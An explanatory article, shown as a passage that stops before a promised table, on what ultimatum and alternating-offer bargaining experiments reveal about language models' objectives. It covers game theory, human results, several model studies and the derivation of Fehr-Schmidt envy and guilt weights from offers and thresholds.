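# What ultimatum and alternating-offer bargaining reveal about language-model objectives

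## What are the two bargaining games, and what does theory predict?

In the ultimatum game and alternating-offer bargaining, two players must agree on how to divide a sum of money. If they never agree, they get nothing. Economists have run both games in laboratories since the 1980s to learn how far people pursue their own gain and how far they care about a fair division. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games. They are interested partly because AI is already used in real negotiations. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) point to Walmart, which negotiates terms with suppliers through AI chatbots, and to a model that haggles on behalf of sellers in a Chinese second-hand market. Researchers also want to learn what the models' choices reveal about their objectives. A player who gives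 away half the money when a much smaller share would be enough may care about fairness, may expect a smaller offer to fail, or may have misread the game. To tell these explanations apart, researchers usually compare the player's choices with those of a player who wants only money.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is played once by two players. The proposer suggests how to split a pot of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer but can't make a counteroffer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

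Suppose the pot is 100 points, offers come in whole points, and each player cares only about their own points. The analysis starts with the responder, who moves last. The responder accepts any offer of 1 point or more, because rejecting it brings 0. At an offer of 0, the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The acceptance threshold (s*), the smallest share a responder will accept, is therefore 0% or 1% of the pot, depending on what an indifferent responder does. A proposer who can work this out offers exactly that share and keeps 100 or 99 points.

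This reasoning, from the last move back to the first, is called backward induction. It yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that are best replies at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Including those points rules out empty threats. Suppose a responder vows to reject anything under 50, and the proposer believes it and offers 50. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But it isn't subgame perfect, because if an offer of 10 did arrive, a responder who wants only points would accept it rather than get nothing.

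The prediction depends on more than selfishness. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, it assumes that both players know the rules, look ahead and care only about material payoffs, and that each knows this about the other. An offer of 40 means that at least one of these assumptions has failed, but it doesn't show which one.

### Taking turns

In alternating-offer bargaining, a responder who rejects an offer becomes the proposer and makes a counteroffer, and so on until someone accepts or time runs out. Players have a reason to settle early because delay shrinks their payoffs. Each has a discount factor, δ, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when agreement comes one round later. A player with δ = 0.9 loses a tenth per round, so can wait more easily than a player with δ = 0.5, who loses half. The ultimatum game is the special case with one round.

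Falk's example has two rounds, a pot of 100 and δ = 0.25 for both players. If play reaches the second round, player 2 becomes the proposer in what is now an ultimatum game and takes practically everything. Discounted to the first round, that is worth about 25 points to player 2, so player 1 offers 25 and player 2 accepts. Those 25 points are player 2's continuation value, the amount a player can expect to get by rejecting the current offer and continuing to play. A proposer who wants only money offers the other player exactly their continuation value.

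Fu and colleagues use a three-stage game, which they took from Ochs and Roth's *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989). The pot is 100 points. Player 1 proposes in stages 1 and 3, player 2 in stage 2. Player 1 has δ1 = 0.6, so a point agreed in stage 2 is worth 0.6 to player 1, and a point agreed in stage 3 is worth 0.36. Player 2 has δ2 = 0.4, with corresponding values of 0.4 and 0.16. Working backwards, and letting an indifferent player accept:

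- In stage 3 player 1 makes a final offer. Player 2 gets nothing by refusing, so player 1 takes all 100 points.
- In stage 2 player 2 proposes. By refusing, player 1 can have 100 points one stage later, which are worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 now. Player 2 must offer 60 and keeps 40.
- In stage 1 player 1 proposes. By refusing, player 2 can have 40 points one stage later, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 now. Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

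Player 2 accepts and the game is over in stage 1. Stages 2 and 3 never happen, yet they fix the price.

With these numbers, an offer of 16 is weaker evidence of backward induction than it looks, because a mistaken argument gives the same answer. Player 2 would value the whole pot in stage 3 at 0.16 × 100 = 16, so someone who wrongly thinks player 2's alternative is to hold out for everything in stage 3 also arrives at 16. The two answers match because 1 − δ1 happens to equal δ2. At least one explanation that Fu and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in their experiment, makes this mistake.

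### Bargaining without a last stage

Ariel Rubinstein solved the game with no time limit in 1982. Backward induction needs a final stage to start from, and here there is none. What helps instead is that the situation repeats: whenever player 1 is about to propose, the future looks the same as it did the last time, and likewise for player 2. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 should offer just enough to make player 2 indifferent between accepting now and proposing in the next round:

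1 − x = δ2 · y

Player 2, as proposer, has the mirror-image problem:

1 − y = δ1 · x

Substituting y = 1 − δ1x into the first equation gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Rubinstein also proved that this division is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the players agree to it immediately. The result assumes complete information, so each player knows how impatient the other is.

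When the players are equally patient, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.67, the first proposer gets 60%. The 10 points above an equal split come from moving first, and this advantage shrinks as both players become more patient. The first proposer's share is 52.6% at δ = 0.9 and 50.3% at δ = 0.99. Selfish bargainers therefore approach an equal split when they are both very patient and equally so. Even a small difference in patience can make the split unequal. With δ1 = 0.99 and δ2 = 0.98, the first proposer gets 67%.

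The predicted split can be lopsided when one player is more patient than the other. If δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.5, the player who makes the first offer gets 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the two discount factors are swapped, that player gets only 0.1/0.55, or 18%, and the other player gets 82%.

The predicted split also depends on the length of the game. With the discount factors of the three-stage game (0.6 and 0.4), Rubinstein's formula gives player 1 about 79 points in a game with no fixed end. In games with a fixed end, player 1 gets 100 points with one stage, 60 with two, 84 with three, 74 with four and 80 with five. The prediction varies because the player who makes the final proposal has an advantage, and this effect shrinks as the number of stages grows. Anyone comparing a model's offer with "the equilibrium" therefore has to say which game the prompt described.

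### What people do

People do not play the ultimatum game as theory predicts. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, with pots of up to 10 German marks. According to Falk's summary, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered exactly half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32% and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Later studies found slightly higher offers. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) puts the average at a little over 40% and the most common offer at half, drawing on surveys that include a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen. Responders often reject offers below 20%, according to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026).

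These averages don't show how much offers vary between societies. In a comparison of small-scale societies that Falk reproduces, mean offers range from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, Indonesia, so "human-like" is a loose standard for judging a model.

Alternating-offer games gave economists more to test, because the predicted division changes with the players' discount factors. Behaviour mostly did not change with it. Güth and Tietz ran a two-round game in which the equilibrium offer was 10% in one version and 90% in the other. Average offers on the first try were 24% and 30%. Ochs and Roth, with a pot of 30 dollars, varied the two players' discount factors separately. In a two-round game only player 2's discount factor should matter, since player 1 never gets to propose again. When both discount factors were 0.4, offers converged on the predicted 40%, but when player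 1's rose to 0.6 and player 2's stayed at 0.4, offers were indistinguishable from half. Heggedal and McKay, in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, summarise the Ochs and Roth results as showing no sensitivity to discount factors at all. Falk's account by treatment suggests a more mixed result, with the theory predicting offers well in one treatment and badly in a similar one.

Responders in the Ochs and Roth experiment rejected 16% of first offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for a split that was worth less to them, after discounting, than the offer they had refused. In the 100-point game above, a costly rejection like this would be player 2 refusing 30 points and then asking for 60 in stage 2, when 60 points are worth only 24. Nobody who wanted only money and could do the multiplication would do this. Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers' utility includes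 something other than money. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, a survey of these experiments, add that the evidence shows people resisting unfair treatment of themselves, which is different from trying to be fair. A bargainer who forgets to discount would also make costly rejections, so the inference requires players who understand the rules.

People don't always settle near equal shares. Zwick and Mak compare two experiments with no time limit. In one, delay shrank the pot by a percentage, as in the formula above. Theory predicted that the first mover would get 91%, 60% or 18%, depending on the condition, but people settled near equal shares in all three. In the other, each round cost each player a fixed sum, and theory predicted that the player with the lower cost would get nearly everything. With some experience, the low-cost players largely did. The same kind of people looked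 fair-minded under one rule and ruthless under the other, so we should be cautious about inferring a stable taste for fairness from a single game.

### How a model plays

To have a language model play these games, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the game, and a program extracts the move from the model's reply. Most models generate text with some randomness, so researchers repeat the same prompt many times and look at the spread of answers.

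Fu and colleagues use a prompt with two parts. The fixed part describes the stages, both players' discount factors and the rule that both get zero if they don't agree, and it ends with the instruction "Try to earn as many points as possible." The changing part gives the model's role, the current stage and the offers so far in that game. The model must reply with a whole number to make an offer, and with true or false to accept or reject one. If it rejects an offer before the last stage, it must include its next proposal in the same reply. It keeps no memory from one game to the next.

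Araujo and Uhlig do not state a goal in their prompts. They describe a sum to distribute, explain what happens if the other side declines, and ask the proposer how much to propose and why. They vary whether the model decides for itself or advises a human user, and whether the other player is a person or another AI. They ask responders for the lowest share they would accept, which gives the acceptance threshold directly. An experimenter who puts single offers to a responder has to infer that threshold from many answers. Araujo and Uhlig require a written rationale followed by the numbers, whereas Polachek and colleagues tell the model to return its offer as a number alone.

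Each of these details changes what a choice is evidence of. If the prompt tells the model to earn as many points as it can, a generous offer is not clear evidence of the model's own preferences. It may be a poor attempt at the assigned task, or a shrewd one by a proposer that expects humans to refuse low offers. If the prompt states no goal, the model's goal has to come from its training and the wording of the question. Experimenters had the same difficulty with people. In 1985 Binmore, Shaked and Sutton reported that players in a two-round game moved to the equilibrium offer of 25 pence in 100 after playing once in the other role. Falk points out that the players' instructions had included, in capitals, the line "YOU WILL BE DOING US A FAVOUR IF YOU SIMPLY MAXIMISED YOUR WINNINGS".

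Economists pay human subjects so that points in the game stand for something the subjects want. Experiments on language models can't reproduce this, because a model's points exist only as words in the prompt.

A model may also know the theory without acting on it. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as equilibrium solvers, giving a model a game to solve after first checking it on problems with known answers. A model could pass such a check, compute 16 correctly, and still offer 40 when playing the game itself.

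### What "objective" means

In this line of work, an objective is a utility function. It assigns a number to every possible outcome and fits a player to the extent that the player picks the outcomes with higher numbers. For the player in the derivations above, the number is just their own payoff. Other functions add terms. The one by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, for example, subtracts an amount if the player gets less than the other player, and also if the player gets more. Saying that a model has such an objective summarises its choices in a compact form that might predict further choices. It implies nothing about whether the model feels envy or wants anything in the way people do.

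Choices alone rarely reveal a proposer's objective, because the best offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. To test whether models maximise the proposer's payoff, Araujo and Uhlig assume that a human responder accepts only offers of 25% or more. The most a proposer can then make from 100 dollars is 75, so a proposer who offers half forgoes a third of the attainable payoff, and one who offers 10 is rejected and forgoes all of it. The models forgo much of the attainable payoff by this measure, and Araujo and Uhlig conclude that they do not seek to maximise expected payoff. But a proposer convinced that people refuse anything under half would maximise expected payoff by offering half, so the conclusion depends on the 25% assumption.

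Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this problem. Araujo and Uhlig collected a rationale with every offer, but they warn that these rationales do not reliably show that any coherent optimisation produced the offers. In some, the model called the game zero-sum, which is wrong because a rejection leaves both players worse off. In others, it recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although the game ends after one offer.

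## What do language models offer and accept in the ultimatum game?

Early work looked at the responder, whose choice is simpler. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first circulated in 2022) tested five of OpenAI's GPT models on every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 out of a $10 pot. Each prompt told a short story about two named people, such as a Mr. Wagner who offers a Ms. Huang $4, and stopped just before the responder's decision, rather than asking the model what it would do itself. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, and averaged over 10,000 pairs of names.

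The largest of the five models accepted higher offers more often, much as people do. It almost always accepted half the pot or more, and rarely accepted 0 or 1 dollar. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate, so they had no clear acceptance threshold.

The human-like curve may partly reflect recall of the training data. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their three other experiments in case the training data included the originals, but they used the ultimatum game in its familiar form. Acceptance also varied with the names used. At an offer of 2 dollars, mean acceptance was 60% when a man responded to a woman's offer and 20% when a woman responded to a man's. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the experiment tested how a model simulates other people's choices, which may differ from what it would choose for itself.

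### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig's January 2026 results cover six models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, and a 32B model from DeepSeek. The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The DeepSeek model was trained on the output of the company's larger R1 reasoning model, so its results don't describe R1 itself. All six models are small or have since been superseded. The researchers ran five of them on a notebook computer, and Mistral 7B dates from 2023.

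Each model faced pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. For each pot there were four pairings, because the model either decided for itself or advised a user, and the other side was either a person or an AI. That makes 16 prompts for the proposer and 16 for the responder. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions of each prompt, and settled on 50 when they saw how little the replies varied. They threw out incomplete replies and those in which the two shares did not add up to the pot. The averages over all the remaining replies were:

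| Model | Mean offer (% of pot) | Mean stated acceptance threshold (% of pot) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Only GPT-5 mini comes close to the equilibrium in both roles. Mistral and the small Llama make hyper-fair offers on average, giving the responder more than half. Every model offers more than its stated minimum for accepting an offer, and the gap is widest for Llama 70B, which offers 44% and would accept 10%.

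Averaged across the four pairings, Llama 70B's offer is also the closest to what people offer, which is a little over 40%, but the resemblance disappears when the pairings are separated.

### What the averages hide

Araujo and Uhlig fitted an equation to each model's offers, with terms for the size of the pot, who the proposer is, who the responder is, and the combination of the two. The table below gives the offers this equation implies, as percentages of the pot, for a pot of about $316, the middle of the range of pot sizes on a logarithmic scale.

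| Model | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising a user, facing an AI | Advising a user, facing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 30 | 50 | 10 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 73 | 3 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 83 | 61 | 63 |

Llama 70B gives away nearly everything when it plays for itself against another AI, but it recommends offering 3% when a user asks for advice on the same game. None of its four figures is near their 44% average, which looks human because it mixes two extremes.

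Llama 70B may be selfless with its own money and careful with the user's, or it may be responding to a difference in the prompts' wording. The advice prompt opens with "I need your help with an economic problem", while the prompt that has the model decide for itself does not. A model trained on many economics textbooks may answer an "economic problem" with the textbook solution, whoever the money belongs to. Araujo and Uhlig did not vary the phrase separately, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

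Offers also depend on whether the responder is a person or an AI. When they play for themselves, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, Mistral and the small Llama all offer more to a person than to an AI. This would make sense if machines could be expected to accept the low offers that people often refuse. Gemma does the opposite. When advising a user, it recommends offering about 3% to another person, which most people would probably refuse, and 43% to an AI.

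These figures are approximate, more so for some models than for others. The equation accounts for 77% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers but only 13% in Mistral's, whose replies to the same prompt vary more. Most of the models give nearly identical replies to the same prompt. This makes their offers predictable, as Araujo and Uhlig point out, but it also means that 50 repetitions provide little more information than a few. Testing a model's generosity would require varying the wording, but each pairing had only one wording.

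### Bigger pots

In equilibrium the proposer offers next to nothing whatever the size of the pot, but most of the models' offers varied with it. Each tenfold increase in the pot lowered the average offer by 13 percentage points for Llama 3B, 9 for Llama 70B, and 5 for both DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma's rose by 6 points. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move towards the rational benchmark as the stakes rise.

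This conclusion looks too general when the results are broken down by pairing, because larger stakes moved some offers closer to the equilibrium and others far from it. DeepSeek's decline comes almost entirely from the case where it plays for itself against another AI. Its estimated offer there falls from about half of a $10 pot to about 6% of a $10,000 pot, using a version of the equation that lets the effect of pot size differ between pairings. When the responder is a person, DeepSeek offers close to half at every pot size. Gemma's offers show a similar decline when it plays for itself against an AI, from 50% to 5%. But when Gemma advises a user who faces an AI, the offer it recommends rises from almost nothing at $10 to 86% at $10,000.

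Thresholds also vary with the pairing. When Llama 3B responds for a user, its threshold is half the pot at every pot size. When it responds for itself to another AI, its threshold is 23% at $10 and falls to about zero at the larger pots. In that same pairing, Llama 70B's threshold rises from 2% at $10 to 53% at $10,000, though as proposer it offers nearly the whole pot.

A model's advice on what to offer can also be inconsistent with what it says it would accept. DeepSeek recommends that users offer an AI about 10%. But when prompted as an AI receiving an offer from a person, its stated minimum is about 27% of a $10 pot and 13% of a $10,000 pot. If another copy of DeepSeek acted on its stated minimum, it would reject the recommended offer at all four stakes, leaving the user with nothing. When recommending an offer, DeepSeek evidently doesn't predict the responder's decision from what it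 would accept itself.

### Three modes

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' answers into three modes. In "Spock Mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, the proposer keeps almost everything and the responder accepts almost anything. In "Human Mode", the proposer offers a nearly equal split and the responder rejects low offers. In "Altruistic Mode", which they had not expected, the proposer offers considerably more than half. They also considered whether the models merely copy results from the experimental literature, and judged from the models' written reasons that this plays little or no role.

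A model's mode depends on the prompt, so the modes describe individual answers better than they describe models. Llama 70B is in Altruistic Mode when it plays for itself against an AI, but in Spock Mode when it advises a user in the same situation. When both players are AIs, DeepSeek goes from Human Mode to Spock Mode as the pot grows. A buyer who wanted a tough negotiator therefore could not choose one by looking up a model's mode.

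The names also suggest motives that the numbers alone do not establish. Araujo and Uhlig kept the label "altruistic", although the abstract of their revised paper attributes those offers to "acceptance risk", the chance that the responder refuses.

### Larger and newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) is the widest comparison that includes large commercial models. It covers 25 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 38 games include an ultimatum game with a pot of 100 tokens.

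Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the pot. OpenAI's newest models offered less, which is broadly consistent with the low offers Araujo and Uhlig found for GPT-5 mini. So offers near half are not limited to small or old models, and capable models from different companies can differ in how much they offer.

Affonso's game differs from Araujo and Uhlig's in that the models play repeated rounds, ten in most of the 38 games, and see the full history before each decision. In a repeated game, a player may make a generous offer to win the other side's goodwill, or refuse a poor offer to get a better one next time, so an offer of 45% is weaker evidence about fairness than the same offer in a game played once. There is also little data on the large models. Nine of them, including the three named above, played each game once against each of a set of programmed opponents, whereas the 16 mostly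 cheaper models played five times per pairing, against one another and against themselves.

Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the one-shot game. The models range from about 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and several are from older generations. Each played both roles, with a pot of 100 points. On average, seven models offered between 47 and 51% of the pot, three offered about a fifth, and one offered 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came within five points of the human average of 40%.

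Size doesn't explain the differences. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 4B model offered 50%, the 8B model 22%, the 14B model 50% and the 32B model 49%. Models with the same name can also make different offers in different experiments. A Mistral 7B model offered 51% on average here, but 62% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. The prompts differed, and the exact version of the model may have too.

Average offers in these experiments range from 7.5 to 68% of the pot. Most are far above the equilibrium. Offers near half are common, but they vary too much by model and prompt for "about half" to be a good summary. GPT-5 mini offers very little, and changing the prompt can move a single model across most of that range.

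### Stated thresholds and live choices

Much less is known about responders, partly because researchers question them in different ways. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the model states the minimum it would accept, but its answer has no consequences. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks for a minimum, but makes it binding: if the other player offers less, "you reject and both of you receive 0". Economists call this the strategy method, because the player commits to a plan before seeing the offer. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead gives the model a specific offer out of 100 tokens, lists what each side would get, and asks it to accept or reject.

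When a model states the lowest offer it would accept, it is describing a general policy, and its answer may draw on what it has read about the game, including the advice that a rational responder should take anything above zero. With a live offer, the model decides only whether to take, say, 10 tokens now while someone else keeps 90. Aher and colleagues remark that people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions, and there is no reason to assume that models are more consistent.

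Asking a model for its threshold also assumes that it has one. Unlike responses to a series of actual offers, a single number can't show that the model would accept 20, refuse 30 and accept 40, or that it would ignore the offer altogether.

Bin Tareaf collected live choices systematically. In his first design, each model responded to offers that the same model had made as proposer, so a model that always offered half never saw a low offer. He therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points and ran twenty games at each. He also ran the schedule under a second rule that gives the responder 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants only points should accept all nine offers under the ordinary rule, but refuse anything below 40 under the second. Offers between 30 and 40 are informative under the second rule because a model that just follows the human pattern of rejecting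 offers below about a third would accept them, while a model that works out the payoffs would not.

Under the second rule, which pays the responder 40 for rejecting, only one of the twelve models put its threshold in the right place. It was a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and the only one trained to reason before answering. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models raised their thresholds, but not to the right point. Two others lowered theirs, one from 33 to 10, which makes no sense when rejecting pays more than it did before. Qwen3-32B had no threshold under the ordinary rule. Under the second rule, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting would have paid more. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a remembered human threshold.

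Some models showed no clear threshold on the schedule of offers. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B rejected offers too rarely and too erratically to reveal one, somewhat like the small models in 2022, whose responses were flat. Two others refused practically every offer under the ordinary rule, where refusing always costs money. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

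Bin Tareaf concludes that a responder's choices are evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes only if they show a threshold that moves with the incentive. This standard is too strict for a player who insists on half because anything less seems unfair, since a payment of 40 for rejecting gives that player no reason to change the threshold. But the standard is useful for judging Qwen3-8B. Under the ordinary rule, the model responds exactly as a player who wants only points would, and the second rule shows that it was accepting offers regardless of their size.

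The thresholds that models stated in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment have not been tested in this way. The closest comparison is for Mistral 7B, which stated an average minimum of 47% in that experiment and had a threshold of 50 in Bin Tareaf's live games under the ordinary rule. This agreement is reassuring, but only for one old model. For GPT-5 mini, the model closest to equilibrium play, the evidence is a stated minimum of 0.2%. Araujo and Uhlig never actually offered it 1%, and they did not change what it would get for refusing.

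## How are offers and rejections turned into weights on payoff and fairness?

A threshold of 16% or an average offer of 33% describes what a model did in one game. To compare models with people, or to predict their choices in a different game, researchers convert such figures into the weights of a utility function. A common choice for ultimatum games is the Fehr-Schmidt function (1999), which has only two weights, and deriving them takes a few lines of algebra.

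### The utility function

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted one model to explain why people share in bargaining experiments but behave selfishly in competitive markets. They assumed that some players care about their own money and also dislike inequality between themselves and others. If player i gets x_i and the other player gets x_j, player i's utility is

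U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first term is player i's own money. The second term applies only when the other player gets more, and it subtracts α, the envy weight, for each unit of the difference. The third term applies only when player i gets more, and it subtracts β, the guilt weight, for each unit of the difference. With an equal split, utility is just player i's own money. A player with α = β = 0 is the selfish player of standard theory.

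Suppose two players with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 consider splitting 100 points 80 to 20. The player with 80 is 60 points ahead and has a utility of 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65. The player with 20 is 60 points behind and has a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. If they fail to agree, both get 0 points and have a utility of 0, so the player with 20 prefers no deal to this split.

Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights in three ways. β is at least 0, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead, although Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist. β is below 1, because a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead by a dollar. And β is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. α has no upper limit. A player with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player.

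When a player who is ahead gives the other player one point, their own payoff falls by one and their lead shrinks by two. They are therefore indifferent between keeping the point and giving it away if their guilt weight β is 0.5, and they prefer to give it away if β is higher.

The function also takes an equal split as the standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt justify this by noting that subjects in laboratory experiments arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. A language model's prompt may not establish any of this. When a model advises a user, it has no payoff of its own, so the weights can only describe how its advice trades off the user's money against the other player's.

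### From a threshold to an envy weight

Let the pot be 1 and let s be the share offered to the responder, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s. If s is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth

s − α(1 − 2s)

and rejecting is worth 0. The responder accepts when the first quantity is at least 0, which rearranges to s(1 + 2α) ≥ α. The acceptance threshold is therefore

s* = α / (1 + 2α)

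The threshold is 0 when α = 0, 20% when α = 1/3, and 30% when α = 0.75. It approaches but never reaches 50% as α grows. A responder with β below 1 accepts any offer of half or more, since they would rather be ahead than have nothing.

Solving for α gives the formula that converts an observed threshold into an envy weight:

α = s* / (1 − 2s*)

The table applies it to the average minimum shares that Araujo and Uhlig collected from six models. The last column shows what α would be if the average were one percentage point higher.

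| Model | Stated threshold (% of pot) | α | α with a threshold one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 16.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7 | 7.10 | 10.42 |

Raising the threshold s* by one point increases DeepSeek's α by 0.02 and Mistral's by more than 3, because the slope of the formula, 1/(1 − 2s*)², is about 2 at DeepSeek's threshold and about 230 at Mistral's. A steeper slope also magnifies sampling error. Araujo and Uhlig's standard errors for the two average thresholds are almost the same, about 0.45 points, but the resulting 95% intervals for α are 0.23 to 0.27 for DeepSeek and 5.5 to 9.9 for Mistral. Even these intervals are too narrow, because repetitions of the same prompt add little information.

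The formula divides by zero at a threshold of exactly half. Mistral 7B's 50% threshold in Bin Tareaf's live games is close to the 47% in the table, but 50% gives an infinite envy weight, while 47% gives about 7. An average of α over several models or prompts can therefore take almost any value if one of them leads to rejecting all offers below half.

Experiments with people face this problem too. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) asked 72 people whether they would accept each possible whole-pound offer from a £20 pot, and could calculate weights for 61. Eight of the 61 refused everything below half. Their answers show only that α is at least 4.5, so Blanco and colleagues recorded 4.5. This arbitrary figure was acceptable because their main tests used only the ranking of the players.

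No values of α and β can produce some of the stated thresholds. When Llama 3.2 3B responds for itself to a person, Araujo and Uhlig's equations put its minimum at between 58 and 69% of a $10 pot, depending on the terms in the equation, so it would refuse an even split. But an even split leaves no gap between the two payoffs, so accepting it is worth half the pot whatever α and β are, and rejecting it is worth nothing. The α of 1.32 in the table comes from averaging this minimum with the model's lower minimums in the other pairings, and it doesn't fit any single pairing.

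### From an offer to a guilt weight

The proposer's side is harder, because a proposer's best offer depends on the responder. Suppose first that the proposer knows the threshold s*. Any offer from s* up to one half gets accepted and leaves the proposer ahead by 1 − 2s. The proposer's utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s

If β is below 0.5, the number multiplying s is negative, so every extra point offered lowers the proposer's utility, and the best offer is s*, the smallest one the responder will take. If β is above 0.5, utility rises with the offer up to half the pot, which is the best offer. With a threshold of 20 in a pot of 100, a proposer with β = 0.3 gets a utility of 80 − 0.3 × 60 = 62 from offering 20, and only 50 from offering half. A proposer with β = 0.7 gets 80 − 0.7 × 60 = 38 from offering 20, which is less than the 50 from offering half.

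An offer therefore only bounds β. An offer of half implies that β is at least 0.5, and an offer at the threshold implies that it is at most 0.5. Proposers with β = 0.05 and β = 0.45 make the same offer, as do proposers with 0.55 and 0.95. If the threshold is itself close to half, the offer does not even bound β, because selfish and guilty proposers both offer about half. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that the observed choices are compatible with more than one set of weights.

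Offers strictly between the threshold and one half fit only a guilt weight β of exactly 0.5, which gives the proposer the same utility from all of them. Four of the six models in the table above have average offers in this range. Many proposers are unlikely to have exactly this guilt weight. More likely, the proposer doesn't know the threshold, so its offer also depends on its acceptance belief, the probability it assigns to each offer being accepted.

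Blanco and colleagues therefore gave up on estimating β from ultimatum offers. In their data, enough responders refused low offers that even a proposer with β = 0 would have done best to offer half. They used a modified dictator game instead, in which the other player has no say. The dictator chooses between keeping £20 while the other player gets nothing, and an equal outcome of £x each. The experimenters ask about every whole number of pounds from 0 to 20 and look for the point where the dictator switches. At that point the two options are equally good, so 20 − 20β = x, and

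β = 1 − x/20

A dictator who would give up the £20 for as little as £5 each has β = 0.75, while one who holds out for £15 each has β = 0.25. A lower switching point means stronger guilt, because the dictator gives up more money for equality.

Neither weight can explain a hyper-fair offer, one above half, if the proposer is sure that half would be accepted. When the offered share s is above half, the proposer gets less than the responder, and its utility is (1 − s) − α(2s − 1). Each additional point it offers lowers its payoff by one point and widens the gap by two, so offering exactly half is always better when α and β are zero or above. This prediction fit the human experiments that Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain, in which people made virtually no offers above half.

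No single pair of weights fits both roles for models such as Mistral 7B if the proposer is confident that half would be enough. Mistral offers 62% of the pot on average and keeps 38%, but as responder it asks for 47%, so it would refuse the share it keeps. The small Llama has a smaller gap, keeping 32% and asking for 36%. An α below −0.5 would make a proposer want to give away more than half, but a responder with that weight would accept anything.

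### Estimating weights from inconsistent answers

So far a responder with a threshold of 20% accepts 21% every time and refuses 19% every time. A language model that samples its words may accept an offer in 70 runs out of 100, and one acceptance below the threshold would contradict the theory outright. Economists deal with this by letting the utility function determine how likely each choice is. Under the logit rule, the probability of accepting an offer below half is

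P(accept s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ[s − α(1 − 2s)]))

The expression in square brackets is the utility of accepting, and rejecting has utility 0. The precision parameter κ measures how strongly choices follow utility. When κ is 0, the responder accepts half the time whatever the offer. As κ grows, the curve gets steeper and approaches an exact threshold. At s*, the probability of acceptance is 50% for any κ.

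With α = 0.25, the threshold is 16.7%, and the rule gives these probabilities of acceptance:

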